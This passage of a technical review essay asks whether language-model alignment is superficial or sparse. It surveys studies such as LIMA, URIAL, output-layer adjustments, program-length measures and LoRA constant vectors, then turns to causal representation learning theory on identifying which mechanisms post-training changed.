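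Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, gave models an even narrower preference and measured its effect on a direction they had already found. To find the direction, they wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". Within a paragraph written after the model had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the rule was satisfied from the average afterwards. In Qwen3-8B, this direction seems to track whether the model is on the right course. Pushing activations up along this "value axis" made the model less likely to reconsider its answers to mathematics problems, and pushing them down made it more likely.

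The team then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each of which learned to pick one favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The models picked their favourite 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. The favourite had the highest value in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. This share rose in 44 of the 50 models. In ten models trained to avoid a word, that word had the lowest value in 22% of trials before training and 27% afterwards.

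The change also showed up outside the task. In ordinary sentences, the favourite word's value rose about 25 times as much as that of control words. When asked to use their favourite word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when the team pushed its value up. Control words had no such effect, and words a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

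So DPO linked a new preference to a direction the model already had, even though the training objective didn't refer to that direction. This resembles the reuse of an existing circuit, but the models probably don't use the value axis to choose their word. Their choices changed far more than the value rankings did. In the user's list, which the model reads before answering, the favourite word's value also hardly changed, and raising a word's value there didn't make the original model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues think the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing.

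In the one model tested, a preference for the word "grapefruit" also affected how many comments the model put in its code. This side effect matters for counting mechanisms because even such a small preference changed at least two behaviours. The part of the network that picks the word is still unknown.

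## Is alignment superficial, and would that make it sparse?

Refusal seems to reuse latents from the base model, and DPO attached a favourite word to a direction the model already had. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the more general claim that post-training teaches a model very little. Even if that is true, the change inside the model may not be sparse, because sparsity depends on how many parts change rather than how much the model learns. Evidence for one is therefore often poor evidence for the other.

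### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the hypothesis and proposed that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment only teaches the model which of its known formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200 themselves. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning.

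Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In a test with a smaller model, making the training set 16 times larger didn't raise the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. But after training on 13 safety examples, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

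The experiment shows that 1,000 examples can be enough for good chat, but not that the much larger recipes used since then add only style. It also gives no evidence about sparsity. The team made several passes over the data with ordinary SFT, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT changed at least 85% of the weights in the models they examined.

### Comparing the models token by token

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

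The remaining 7.8% (the paper gives 5% to 7% across three pairs of models) were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and warnings. The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

This is sparsity in the model's output, but the percentages overstate how alike the models are, because the base model was continuing the chat model's text at every position. If the two disagree at 22.3% of positions and the disagreements are evenly spread, a base model writing alone would depart from the chat model's answer at about the fourth or fifth token. The study also has no baseline, and two unrelated models would probably agree at most positions too, because much of any fluent text is easy to predict.

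*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) provides part of the missing control. Yang estimated how many plausible continuations a model has at each point in a response, and found that alignment sharply reduces the number at the start. But the number also falls in base models as a response gets longer. When Yang replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the number rose, then fell again as the model continued. So the models' growing agreement later in a response probably comes partly from the text already written, which leaves fewer sensible ways to continue.

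Lin and colleagues also tried to get the effect of alignment without training. Their prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions and three fixed examples of good answers, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI's models rated the responses on a five-point scale. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with this prompt, compared with 4.67 for its official chat version. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with the prompt and 4.44 after SFT. For Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33. The prompted models were weak at mathematics and programming, and the team say such tasks may still need training.

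URIAL is good evidence that these base models could already behave like assistants. It is weaker evidence about how training changes them, because a prompt changes no weights and may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

### Reasoning improves after style stops improving

The early evidence came mostly from chat, where an answer can be pleasant and wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

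P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value. (This can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%.)

They then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the models' wrong answers. Formatting improvements levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

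In mathematics, the kind of preference score that supported the hypothesis can favour the model that is wrong more often. The team trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24% of the time.

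*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes from token patterns that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

But accuracy can improve without the model gaining a new ability. In *Neural Thickets*, the researchers made 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, added different random noise to each copy's weights, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of problems, and took a vote among their answers. The voted answers were correct on 86.7% of GSM8K. Corrected formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points of that, and another 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong. Random noise contains no arithmetic, so the ability to solve those problems must already have been in the model. Some of the improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues measured could also have come without new abilities, but we can't tell how much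 from their experiments.

### What a new output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part separately. They froze all the base model's layers and trained only an adjustment ΔW to the output matrix W, so that the token scores for a final activation h became

(W + ΔW)h

The training objective was to match the chat model's token probabilities on the same text. The adjusted model can choose different words, but it has to choose them using what the base model's layers have already computed. The table gives the results for Llama 2:

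| Model | Mathematics, correct | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, adjusted output | 14.0% | 0 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, adjusted output | 22.6% | 0 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0 | 0% | 71% |

The adjustment removed all the measured toxicity and harmful answers, but it recovered only a little over half of the gain in mathematics. In one problem the adjusted model set out the same steps as the chat model, then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. The two totals differ by a single token, so this error would add as much to a count of changed tokens as a change to a word like "However".

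Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, for truthfulness as well as mathematics. The evidence on truthfulness comes mostly from the 13B model, because the smaller one recovered nearly all of the gain. The safety result is also limited, since a model that refused every request would get the same perfect scores on toxicity and harm. The adjusted models answer mathematics problems, so they don't refuse everything, but these scores don't measure whether they refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

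If the safety result holds, it is consistent with refusal reusing existing features. An output layer can refuse harmful requests selectively only if the base model's final activation already distinguishes them from other requests. The adjustment is also sparse in location because it changes only one matrix, though that matrix has about 131 million entries in Llama 2 7B. The result shows only that changing this matrix would be enough for safety, since the real chat model's training also changed other weights.

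### The length of the shortest program

By this point "superficial" could mean that a model needs few examples, few trained parameters, only a prompt, or only a new output layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

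C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

A program that solves grade-school mathematics from scratch would presumably be very long, but one that can call a language model might need only a prompt. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that otherwise require long programs can be done with short ones when a pretrained model is available.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the team built programs in several ways and recorded each one's length and score. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples that they unpacked and used to fine-tune the model, and some contained the weights of a trained adapter. Standard Python libraries didn't count towards the length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones, and adapters among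 the longest.

None of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K unaided, but a program of only 545 bytes (4,358 bits) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably the Python script, which takes about 3,700 bits for the prompting methods. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%.

Getting the best score from a pretrained model usually took a longer program. For Olmo 3 7B, the shortest program that reached the best score was about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3.1 megabytes for instruction following. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 6.2 gigabytes for mathematics. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved either model's scores, and the paper's conclusion gives the length needed as less than a kilobyte. Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4%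 to 82.8% for SmolLM3 in mathematics.

The lengths are upper bounds, and the gigabyte figure is probably far above the minimum. At 16 bits per number, 6.2 gigabytes is about 3.1 billion numbers, roughly the size of SmolLM3, so this program is presumably a complete new set of weights. But the training data for the task compress to under 4 megabytes (about 30 million bits). If the weights came from that data, a program less than a thousandth as long could contain the data and regenerate the weights by repeating the training. Both models had also seen training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test during post-training, which could explain part of the drop.

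The final kilobyte is only what a user still has to supply after post-training, because the chat model already contains the rest. The size of what post-training added to the model is closer to the earlier figure, which for Olmo 3 7B is at most a few megabytes per task.

This framework settles some of the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues, because the target score is part of the definition. A model can need one kilobyte to reach 70% and a thousand times more to reach 80%, so quick early gains are compatible with slow later ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a maximum program length for an adaptation to count as superficial, and they see no principled way to choose one. They also tested the output-layer method on Olmo 3 7B and found that its programs were neither short nor accurate. A change can therefore be superficial in Chen and colleagues' sense and still take hundreds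 of megabytes to write down.

### Short descriptions of dense changes

A program's length measures how much information a change contains, but the change can be short to describe and still affect every part of the network. For example, LIMA's 750,000 training tokens would compress to less than 300 kilobytes, even at three bits per token. Anyone with the same base model, code, random seed and hardware could use them to regenerate all 65 billion fine-tuned weights. Any fine-tune on a small dataset has a short description for the same reason, so we learn almost nothing about the inside of the model by finding one.

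A random seed can shorten the description further. In *SeedFlood* (2026), several computers train one model together and exchange only a seed and a number α for each update. Each computer uses the seed to generate a random vector z with one entry for every weight, then adds αz to its copy of the model. The message is the same size for any model, but the update changes every weight and has full rank in every matrix, as random matrices do. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (2023) uses seeds in a similar way to tune all of a model's weights with less than 18 kilobytes of communication.

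The noisy models in *Neural Thickets* have short descriptions too. Identifying which 50 of the 3,000 numbered seeds to keep takes only about 45 bytes. *Neural Thickets* interprets these models' success as a sign that large models are surrounded by specialists in weight space. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing the weights. They added a fixed random number to each vocabulary token's score, again kept the best versions, and let them vote. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all the weights. On another task, noise in a single layer also recovered much of the gain. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting.

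So three changes with equally short descriptions can have similar benefits even if one alters every weight, another alters only one layer, and the third alters no weights. The benefit and the length of the description are therefore not enough to tell which change was made.

### One vector in every layer

These examples use random changes, but trained changes can behave similarly. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 18 models for 17 tasks and 9 behaviours, such as answering in a given language. They split what each adapter adds to the activations into its average over all inputs and a remainder that depends on the input. The average alone kept 85% of the improvement on the tasks. They then trained a single constant vector for each layer and got 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation.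 For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these vectors contain about 40,000 numbers in total, or 80 kilobytes.

Part of this finding is less striking than it looks. The change that a trained adapter made to each input had a cosine of 0.91 with the average change, but an adapter with random weights reached 0.84. The likely reason is that activations have a large part in common. If z is an activation and μ is the average one, an update ΔW adds

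ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

and when μ is large, the constant term ΔWμ is large for almost any ΔW. The results from removing one part or the other are better evidence, and they are less one-sided. On the tasks, the remainder alone still kept 61% of the improvement, so either part could do most of the work.

They also trained updates with no limit on rank. No single direction dominated these updates, which had a median stable rank of 47, but their constant part alone kept 69% of the improvement on behaviours such as a persona or a language. A complicated change to the weights can evidently have a fairly simple effect. But each adapter learned only one task, so the result doesn't extend to preference data that target many behaviours at once.

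The researchers also repeated the experiment on checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, and two of the results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis. After 9 billion tokens, constant vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%, but adaptation didn't help with science questions until after more than 100 billion tokens. A constant vector can hold little knowledge, so it seems to work only once pretraining has supplied the ability. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, however, training with LoRA taught the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, compared with 7 or 8 for constant vectors. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model new abilities, at least when pretraining has barely begun.

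Example answers in the prompt also shifted the activations, but the constant part of that shift was nearly orthogonal to that of LoRA's shift. This supports the earlier doubt about URIAL, since prompting and fine-tuning can produce similar behaviour through different internal changes.

### Long descriptions of sparse changes

Sparse updates can take a great deal of space to describe, because a description has to say which weights changed. Suppose training changes a random 5% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The number of bits needed to name N weights' worth of positions, when a share p of them changed, is about

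N × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))]

For p = 0.05 the bracket is 0.286, which gives 2.29 billion bits, or 286 megabytes. If each changed weight also moves one step up or down at random, the directions take another 50 megabytes. The same arithmetic gives these lengths for other changes to the model:

| Change | Weights changed | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise from a 4-byte seed and a 4-byte scale | 100% | 8 bytes |
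| Every weight one step up or down at random | 100% | 1 gigabyte |
| The first 5% of each matrix one step up | 5% | one sentence |
| A random 5% of weights one step up or down | 5% | 336 megabytes |

Few stored weights change from one reinforcement-learning step to the next, so Miahi and Belilovsky send only the positions and values of those that do. After compression, the message is about 79 times smaller than the full weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is still around 180 megabytes per step, roughly ten thousand times the 18 kilobytes that were enough to tune every weight with seeds.

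The data, the code and the seed determine which weights a real update changes, so a description of the training run may be much shorter than a list of those weights. But the description would be just as short if the run had changed every weight.

Alignment could therefore be superficial without being sparse, as when a constant vector brings out an existing ability by shifting the activations in every layer. It could also be sparse without being superficial. Suppose a developer trains a model to recite a directory of one million random ten-digit phone numbers. Each number contains about 33 bits that pretraining couldn't have supplied, so no program shorter than about 4 megabytes can make the base model recite them all. Yet the MLP in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has well over 100 million weights, which should be more than enough to store the whole directory without changing any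 other weights.

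## When does assuming a sparse change reveal which causes changed?

Neither a small update nor a short description shows what changed inside a model. Assuming that the change was sparse and choosing the explanation with the fewest changed parts does not always show this either. It gave the wrong answer in the earlier model with two weights. Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies when this method would give the right answer.

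Someone observes data x, such as the pixels of an image. Hidden causes z, such as the positions of the objects, produced those data through an unknown function g:

x = g(z)

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as recovering the causes, and the relations between them, from the observations. For a language model, the observation x could be an activation, and the causes z might include how dangerous a request is and how formal the reply should be. The causes are identifiable if every explanation that fits the data perfectly has the same causes, apart from their order and scale. This definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a method can still fail in practice when the causes are identifiable.

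### Why independence is not enough

An obvious first assumption is that the causes vary independently. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that this is enough when g is linear and at most one cause has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that it isn't enough when g is nonlinear.

Suppose there are two independent, continuous causes. We can rescale each one so that both have the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution, which makes a plot of one against the other a round cloud. Rotating the axes by any angle then gives new coordinates that are also independent. At 45 degrees, for example, each new coordinate mixes both original causes. A nonlinear function can undo the rotation and the rescaling, so the mixed causes can produce exactly the same data as the real ones.

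Locatello and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2019 about methods for separating the factors behind images. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) point out in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* that even infinitely many examples of the same kind would not be enough. Researchers need either further assumptions or a different kind of data, such as observations from before and after a change.

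### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations are at different altitudes in the two countries, so their temperatures differ too. But the mechanism that turns altitude into temperature is about the same in both places, so only the mechanism that sets the altitudes differs.

Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: "Small distribution changes tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way". Their reason is that causal mechanisms are separate modules. Changing one doesn't change the others, so there is no particular reason to expect an outside event that alters one to alter them all.

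The change is sparse only when described with the right variables. When a robot's finger pushes a cube, only two objects change position, but a great many pixels change. The number of changed weights similarly depends on the coordinates. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a causal model therefore needs adjusting only in the parts that changed, whereas a model built on the wrong variables may need fine-tuning everywhere.

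In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) formally require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one doesn't, so a change to 99 mechanisms out of 100 would count as sparse. They stress that this is a hypothesis about causal systems and isn't easy to verify.

### Choosing the graph with the fewest shifts

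Perry and colleagues use the hypothesis to work out which variables cause which. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones. In one set of prompts, 50% of the requests are dangerous, and in another, 80% are. If danger causes refusal, only the share of dangerous requests differs between the sets. If refusal caused danger, both the share of requests refused and the share of refused requests that are dangerous would differ, with the first rising from 50% to 74% and the second from 90% to 97%. The explanation with fewer changes has the correct causal direction.

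For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues count the mechanisms that change between each pair of environments and choose the graph with the lowest total. They prove that no candidate has a lower total than the true graph, but others can tie with it, and ruling those out takes many environments. With three variables that are all directly connected, there are six possible graphs. If each mechanism has a 50% chance of differing between any two environments, which is the most favourable case, their bound gives no guarantee with two environments and guarantees the right graph with 95% probability only once there are 34.

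That is a worst-case bound, and fewer environments may be enough in practice. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, the method picked out a single graph that mostly matched the accepted one.

Whether a change is sparse also depends on which environments one compares. If environments A and B differ in one mechanism, and B and C differ in another, each of those comparisons is sparse, but both mechanisms vary when all three are pooled.

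This method assumes that researchers can already measure the variables. Nobody has a list of these variables for a language model, so the theorems about hidden causes are more relevant.

### Sparse connections between hidden causes

In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved that sparsity can sometimes reveal the causes themselves. Their example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, with a record of the commands sent to the robot. The learner has to find variables behind the pixels and a graph of how each variable depends on the previous frame and the commands. Among the models that fit perfectly, it chooses one whose graph has the fewest connections.

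Suppose the learner's variables are the sum and the difference of the robot's and ball's positions. A command that moves only the robot then affects both variables, so the graph needs an extra connection. Variables that mix causes generally require denser graphs, so the rule excludes them. In practice, researchers often add a penalty on connections to the training objective. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this penalty as the sum of the connections' absolute strengths.

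The theorem requires that the function g be reversible and that the causes not affect one another within a single frame. The commands and the past must also influence the causes in sufficiently varied ways. Finally, the pattern of connections must distinguish each cause from the others. Suppose command A affects causes 1 and 2, command B affects 1 and 3, and command C affects 2 and 3. Then cause 1 is the only one that A and B both affect, cause 2 is the only one for A and C, and cause 3 is the only one for B and C. So a command can affect more than one cause, as long as the overlaps between commands identify each cause.

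If the pattern doesn't single out every cause, some of them stay mixed. A later paper, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), drops the requirement that every cause be singled out and uses the graph to determine which causes can be separated using the data. Both papers tested the theory on synthetic data, where the true causes are known.

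### Before-and-after pairs

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio consider pairs of images taken just before and after an action moves some of the objects. Each action adds a fixed but unknown vector to the hidden causes. If the actions together cover every dimension, the learner can recover the causes up to a linear mixture without assuming sparsity. If each action changes only one cause, and the learner looks for changes of that kind, it can recover each cause separately.

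If every action moves both coordinates of a ball, the learner can tell the balls apart but can't separate a ball's horizontal position from its vertical one. Even if each action moves only one cause, when the learner allows two to change at a time, the theorem only guarantees that it can recover the causes in blocks of two, not individually. In the team's experiments with images of balls, the average correlation between learned and true causes was at least 0.975 when each action changed one coordinate, and 0.71 to 0.93 when each action changed two.

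In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) allow the causes to affect one another, so changing one may change others. They prove that before-and-after pairs identify both the causes and the graph that connects them, up to relabelling and rescaling, even if nobody knows which cause each intervention targeted. But each intervention must target at most one cause, every cause must be targeted in some pairs, and the random influences on the other causes must stay the same within a pair. The interventions must also be "perfect", meaning that they cut the targeted cause off from whatever normally determines it.

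*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) shows that interventions that fix a cause at a set value can identify it up to scale, while imperfect interventions may leave it mixed with a few other causes.

### How many interventions?

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) answered this question for linear models in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*. One perfect intervention on each of the d hidden causes is enough, and in the worst case necessary. Researchers also need the original data, for d + 1 datasets in all.

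A small example from the paper shows what goes wrong with one too few. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent random influences, and compare two models:

- In the first, z₂ affects z₁, with z₂ = e₂ and z₁ = e₁ − z₂. The observations are −2z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ − z₂.
- In the other, the causes are independent, with z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = e₂. The observations are −2z₁ + 4z₂ and 2z₁ − 3z₂.

Substituting for z₁ and z₂ gives −2e₁ + 4e₂ and 2e₁ − 3e₂ in both models, so the two models produce identical data. The data would still be identical if an intervention on z₂ cut the variance of e₂ to a quarter. Only an intervention on z₁ would show whether z₂ normally affects z₁. Sparsity doesn't help, because choosing the model with fewer connections would mean choosing the independent model even if the first model were true.

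### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of theory to language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Unlike an ordinary SAE, which encodes activations, a Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between two activations, because two texts may involve many concepts but differ in only a few. Descriptions of two picture frames, for example, might differ in colour and texture but not in shape.

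If δ lists how much each concept changed, and the columns of a matrix A are the concepts' directions, the difference between the activations is

h₂ − h₁ = Aδ

The SSAE learns to encode each difference as a short list of numbers and to rebuild it from them, while keeping the average number of nonzero entries below a limit. (The actual training limits the sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise.)

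With the sparsity limit, the method can recover the direction of each changing concept, up to order and scale. Without it, the method can recover only the subspace that contains all the changes. The theory assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, and that the learner knows how many concepts change across the whole dataset and sets the sparsity limit to the true average.

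The most important condition is that, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first and not the second, and other pairs do the reverse. Several concepts can still change at once. With three concepts, the condition holds even if every pair of texts changes two of them, as long as all three combinations occur. The amounts of change must also vary continuously, so that changes to several concepts don't all lie along one line.

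On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the SSAE showed its clearest gain over a large public SAE in a dataset with two correlated concepts. Its latents had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concept labels, compared with 0.58 for the public SAE. On a refusal dataset, the SSAE scored 0.62 and the public SAE 0.61, while a linear probe trained on the labels reached 0.90. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs are generally better, and they call the empirical evidence preliminary.

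### Two causes that look like one

An example with two causes shows why variety matters. Suppose post-training makes a model more cautious and more polite. In a two-dimensional activation space, caution is the direction (1, 0) and politeness is the direction (1, 1).

If both always increase by one unit, every difference between the chat and base activations is

(1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1)

A single cause with the direction (2, 1) fits these data perfectly. It is the sparser explanation, so a method that minimises the number of causes will return it. More texts won't change this result if they all give the same difference.

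Suppose instead that the two increases vary separately from text to text, but neither is ever zero. The differences then spread over the plane, so one cause can no longer explain them. Almost any two directions in the plane can, and the true pair is no sparser than the others, because each pair requires two active causes for nearly every text.

The causes can be told apart using texts on which only one of them changes. Suppose only caution changes on 50 texts and only politeness changes on another 50. With the true directions, each text needs one active cause, for a total of 100. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each caution text still needs one, but each politeness text needs two, because (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1), so the total is 150. Any other choice of two directions also needs more than 100.

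Even then, the sparsest answer can be wrong if the amounts are fixed. Let 20 texts change caution by one unit, 20 change politeness by one unit, and 60 change both by one unit:

| Directions assumed | Caution only | Politeness only | Both | Total active causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1), the true ones | 20 | 20 | 120 | 160 |
| (1, 0) and (2, 1) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |

The wrong directions need fewer active causes because joint changes are common and all lie along (2, 1). If the amounts varied separately, the joint changes would no longer all lie on that line, and the wrong directions would need 180 active causes. This is why the SSAE theorem requires continuous variation.

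### Does post-training meet the conditions?

The theorems ask for different things, and a base model and its chat version supply only some of them:

| Condition | Example of a result that needs it | One base model and its chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else differs within a pair | Brehmer and colleagues | Yes, if both read the same text |
| The causes produce the data in the same way before and after | Squires and colleagues | Only approximately |
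| Each intervention targets a single cause | Brehmer and colleagues | Probably not |
| Every cause is a target at some point | Squires and colleagues | No, there is only one intervention |
| Interventions cut causes off from their usual influences | Brehmer and colleagues | Probably not |

The matched pairs are an advantage because a model's activations on a given text are fixed, apart from small numerical errors. Any difference between the two models' activations on that text therefore comes from their weights. Biologists rarely have such pairs, which is partly why Squires and colleagues worked with unmatched data.

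But training is a single intervention, even if it altered forty mechanisms together. Running a million texts through both models only measures that intervention more precisely, without adding new ones.

Checkpoints from the separate stages help a little. Tülu 3 has a base model and checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, which gives three changes. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is better than comparing only the first and last, which combines the effects of all three stages. But if we treat each stage as a command in the theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues, and rely on the stages alone to single out every cause, then each cause must be the only one affected by every stage in some set of stages. With three stages, at most three causes can meet this requirement at once, and SFT on hundreds of thousands of varied prompts surely affects more than three by itself. With ten stages the maximum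 would be 252, so further interventions soon become valuable.

Biologists can disrupt many different genes and measure the cells each time, which gives them a variety of interventions that one round of post-training lacks. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* describes a large dataset from such experiments, on which a model that assumed sparse shifts transferred what it had learned better than other recent methods did.

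Perfect interventions are an even worse match for post-training, because they cut a variable off from its causes. Refusal training, if it works, makes a model's decision to refuse depend more on the request than it did before.

### Gradient descent has no reason to change one mechanism at a time

The argument for sparse shifts assumes that mechanisms are separate, so an event that changes one usually leaves the others unchanged. But gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the loss. If a model could refuse more reliably either by recognising danger better or by linking danger more strongly to refusal, training would usually do some of both, as it changed both weights in the two-weight model.

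The changes could still be very unequal, because a mechanism that hardly affects the loss receives only a small gradient. Perry and colleagues note that their method may work even when every mechanism changes, if only a few of the changes are large enough to detect. Post-training might be approximately sparse in this way. But that is a claim about gradient descent, and it needs separate evidence, because the example of the weather in Austria and Switzerland doesn't support it.

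### Can different texts supply the variety?

A more promising idea is to apply an SSAE to the differences between the two models on many texts. Each text would go through both models, whereas Joshi and colleagues ran pairs of texts through one model. A dangerous request might reveal a change in caution, and a request for a summary might reveal a change in length. If different texts bring out different combinations of changes, the variety condition could hold even though training happened only once.

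Some changes would probably violate the theorem's condition. If post-training made every reply more formal, there would be no text where it changed caution but not formality, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the method can separate the two. Subtracting the average difference would remove a constant shift, but not one whose size varies from text to text.

Training may also change the directions that represent the concepts. Suppose the base model's activation is Ac, where c lists how strongly each concept is present, and the chat model's is (A + E)c′. The difference is then

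A(c′ − c) + Ec′

The first term is sparse if few concepts changed. The second depends on every concept in the text whose direction changed, even if its strength did not. This could be a serious problem, because many shared latents in the Gemma crosscoder seemed to have different directions in the two models.

Even if all the conditions held, the method would identify concepts whose activations differ at one layer, which aren't necessarily the mechanisms that training changed. A single changed connection earlier in the network could affect the concepts of caution, length and tone at that layer. If different texts activated different combinations of the three, the method would correctly identify three concepts, even though training changed only one mechanism.

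### What remains identifiable

Even without assuming sparsity, researchers can identify the subspace in which the activations changed if the texts are varied enough. In the example with caution and politeness, this subspace is the whole plane once the two increases vary separately. In a real model it might have a few hundred dimensions out of several thousand. Researchers could replace the chat model's activations within the subspace with the base model's and see which behaviours disappear, without naming any concepts. They shouldn't treat an arbitrary direction in the subspace as a concept, though, because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, steering along it could change every concept in the subspace at once.

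Some causes can be separated even when others can't. If some texts change caution without changing length, and others do the reverse, we may be able to tell those two apart even if caution and politeness always change together. Lachapelle and colleagues describe this kind of result in their theory of partial disentanglement, where some groups of causes can be separated from each other but the causes within a group stay mixed.

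Sometimes the causes that stayed the same are easier to identify than those that changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) describes an earlier result for matched pairs with imperfect interventions, which identifies the block of variables that the interventions neither targeted nor affected indirectly. For post-training, a similar result would establish that some group of causes stayed the same, but not how many others changed.

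The linear theory of Squires and colleagues can also be used to test whether many mechanisms changed. They compare the precision matrix (the inverse of the matrix that records how the observed variables vary together) before and after an intervention. If the intervention changed one mechanism, the difference between the two matrices has a rank of one or two. By the same algebra, changing k mechanisms gives a rank of at most 2k. A difference of rank 10 would therefore mean that at least five mechanisms had changed, whichever they were. A low rank wouldn't prove that few had changed, because several changes can cancel out in these matrices. Random variation in a sample of text is also enough to give the difference full rank, so researchers would first have to measure how much the matrices differ between two samples run through the same model.

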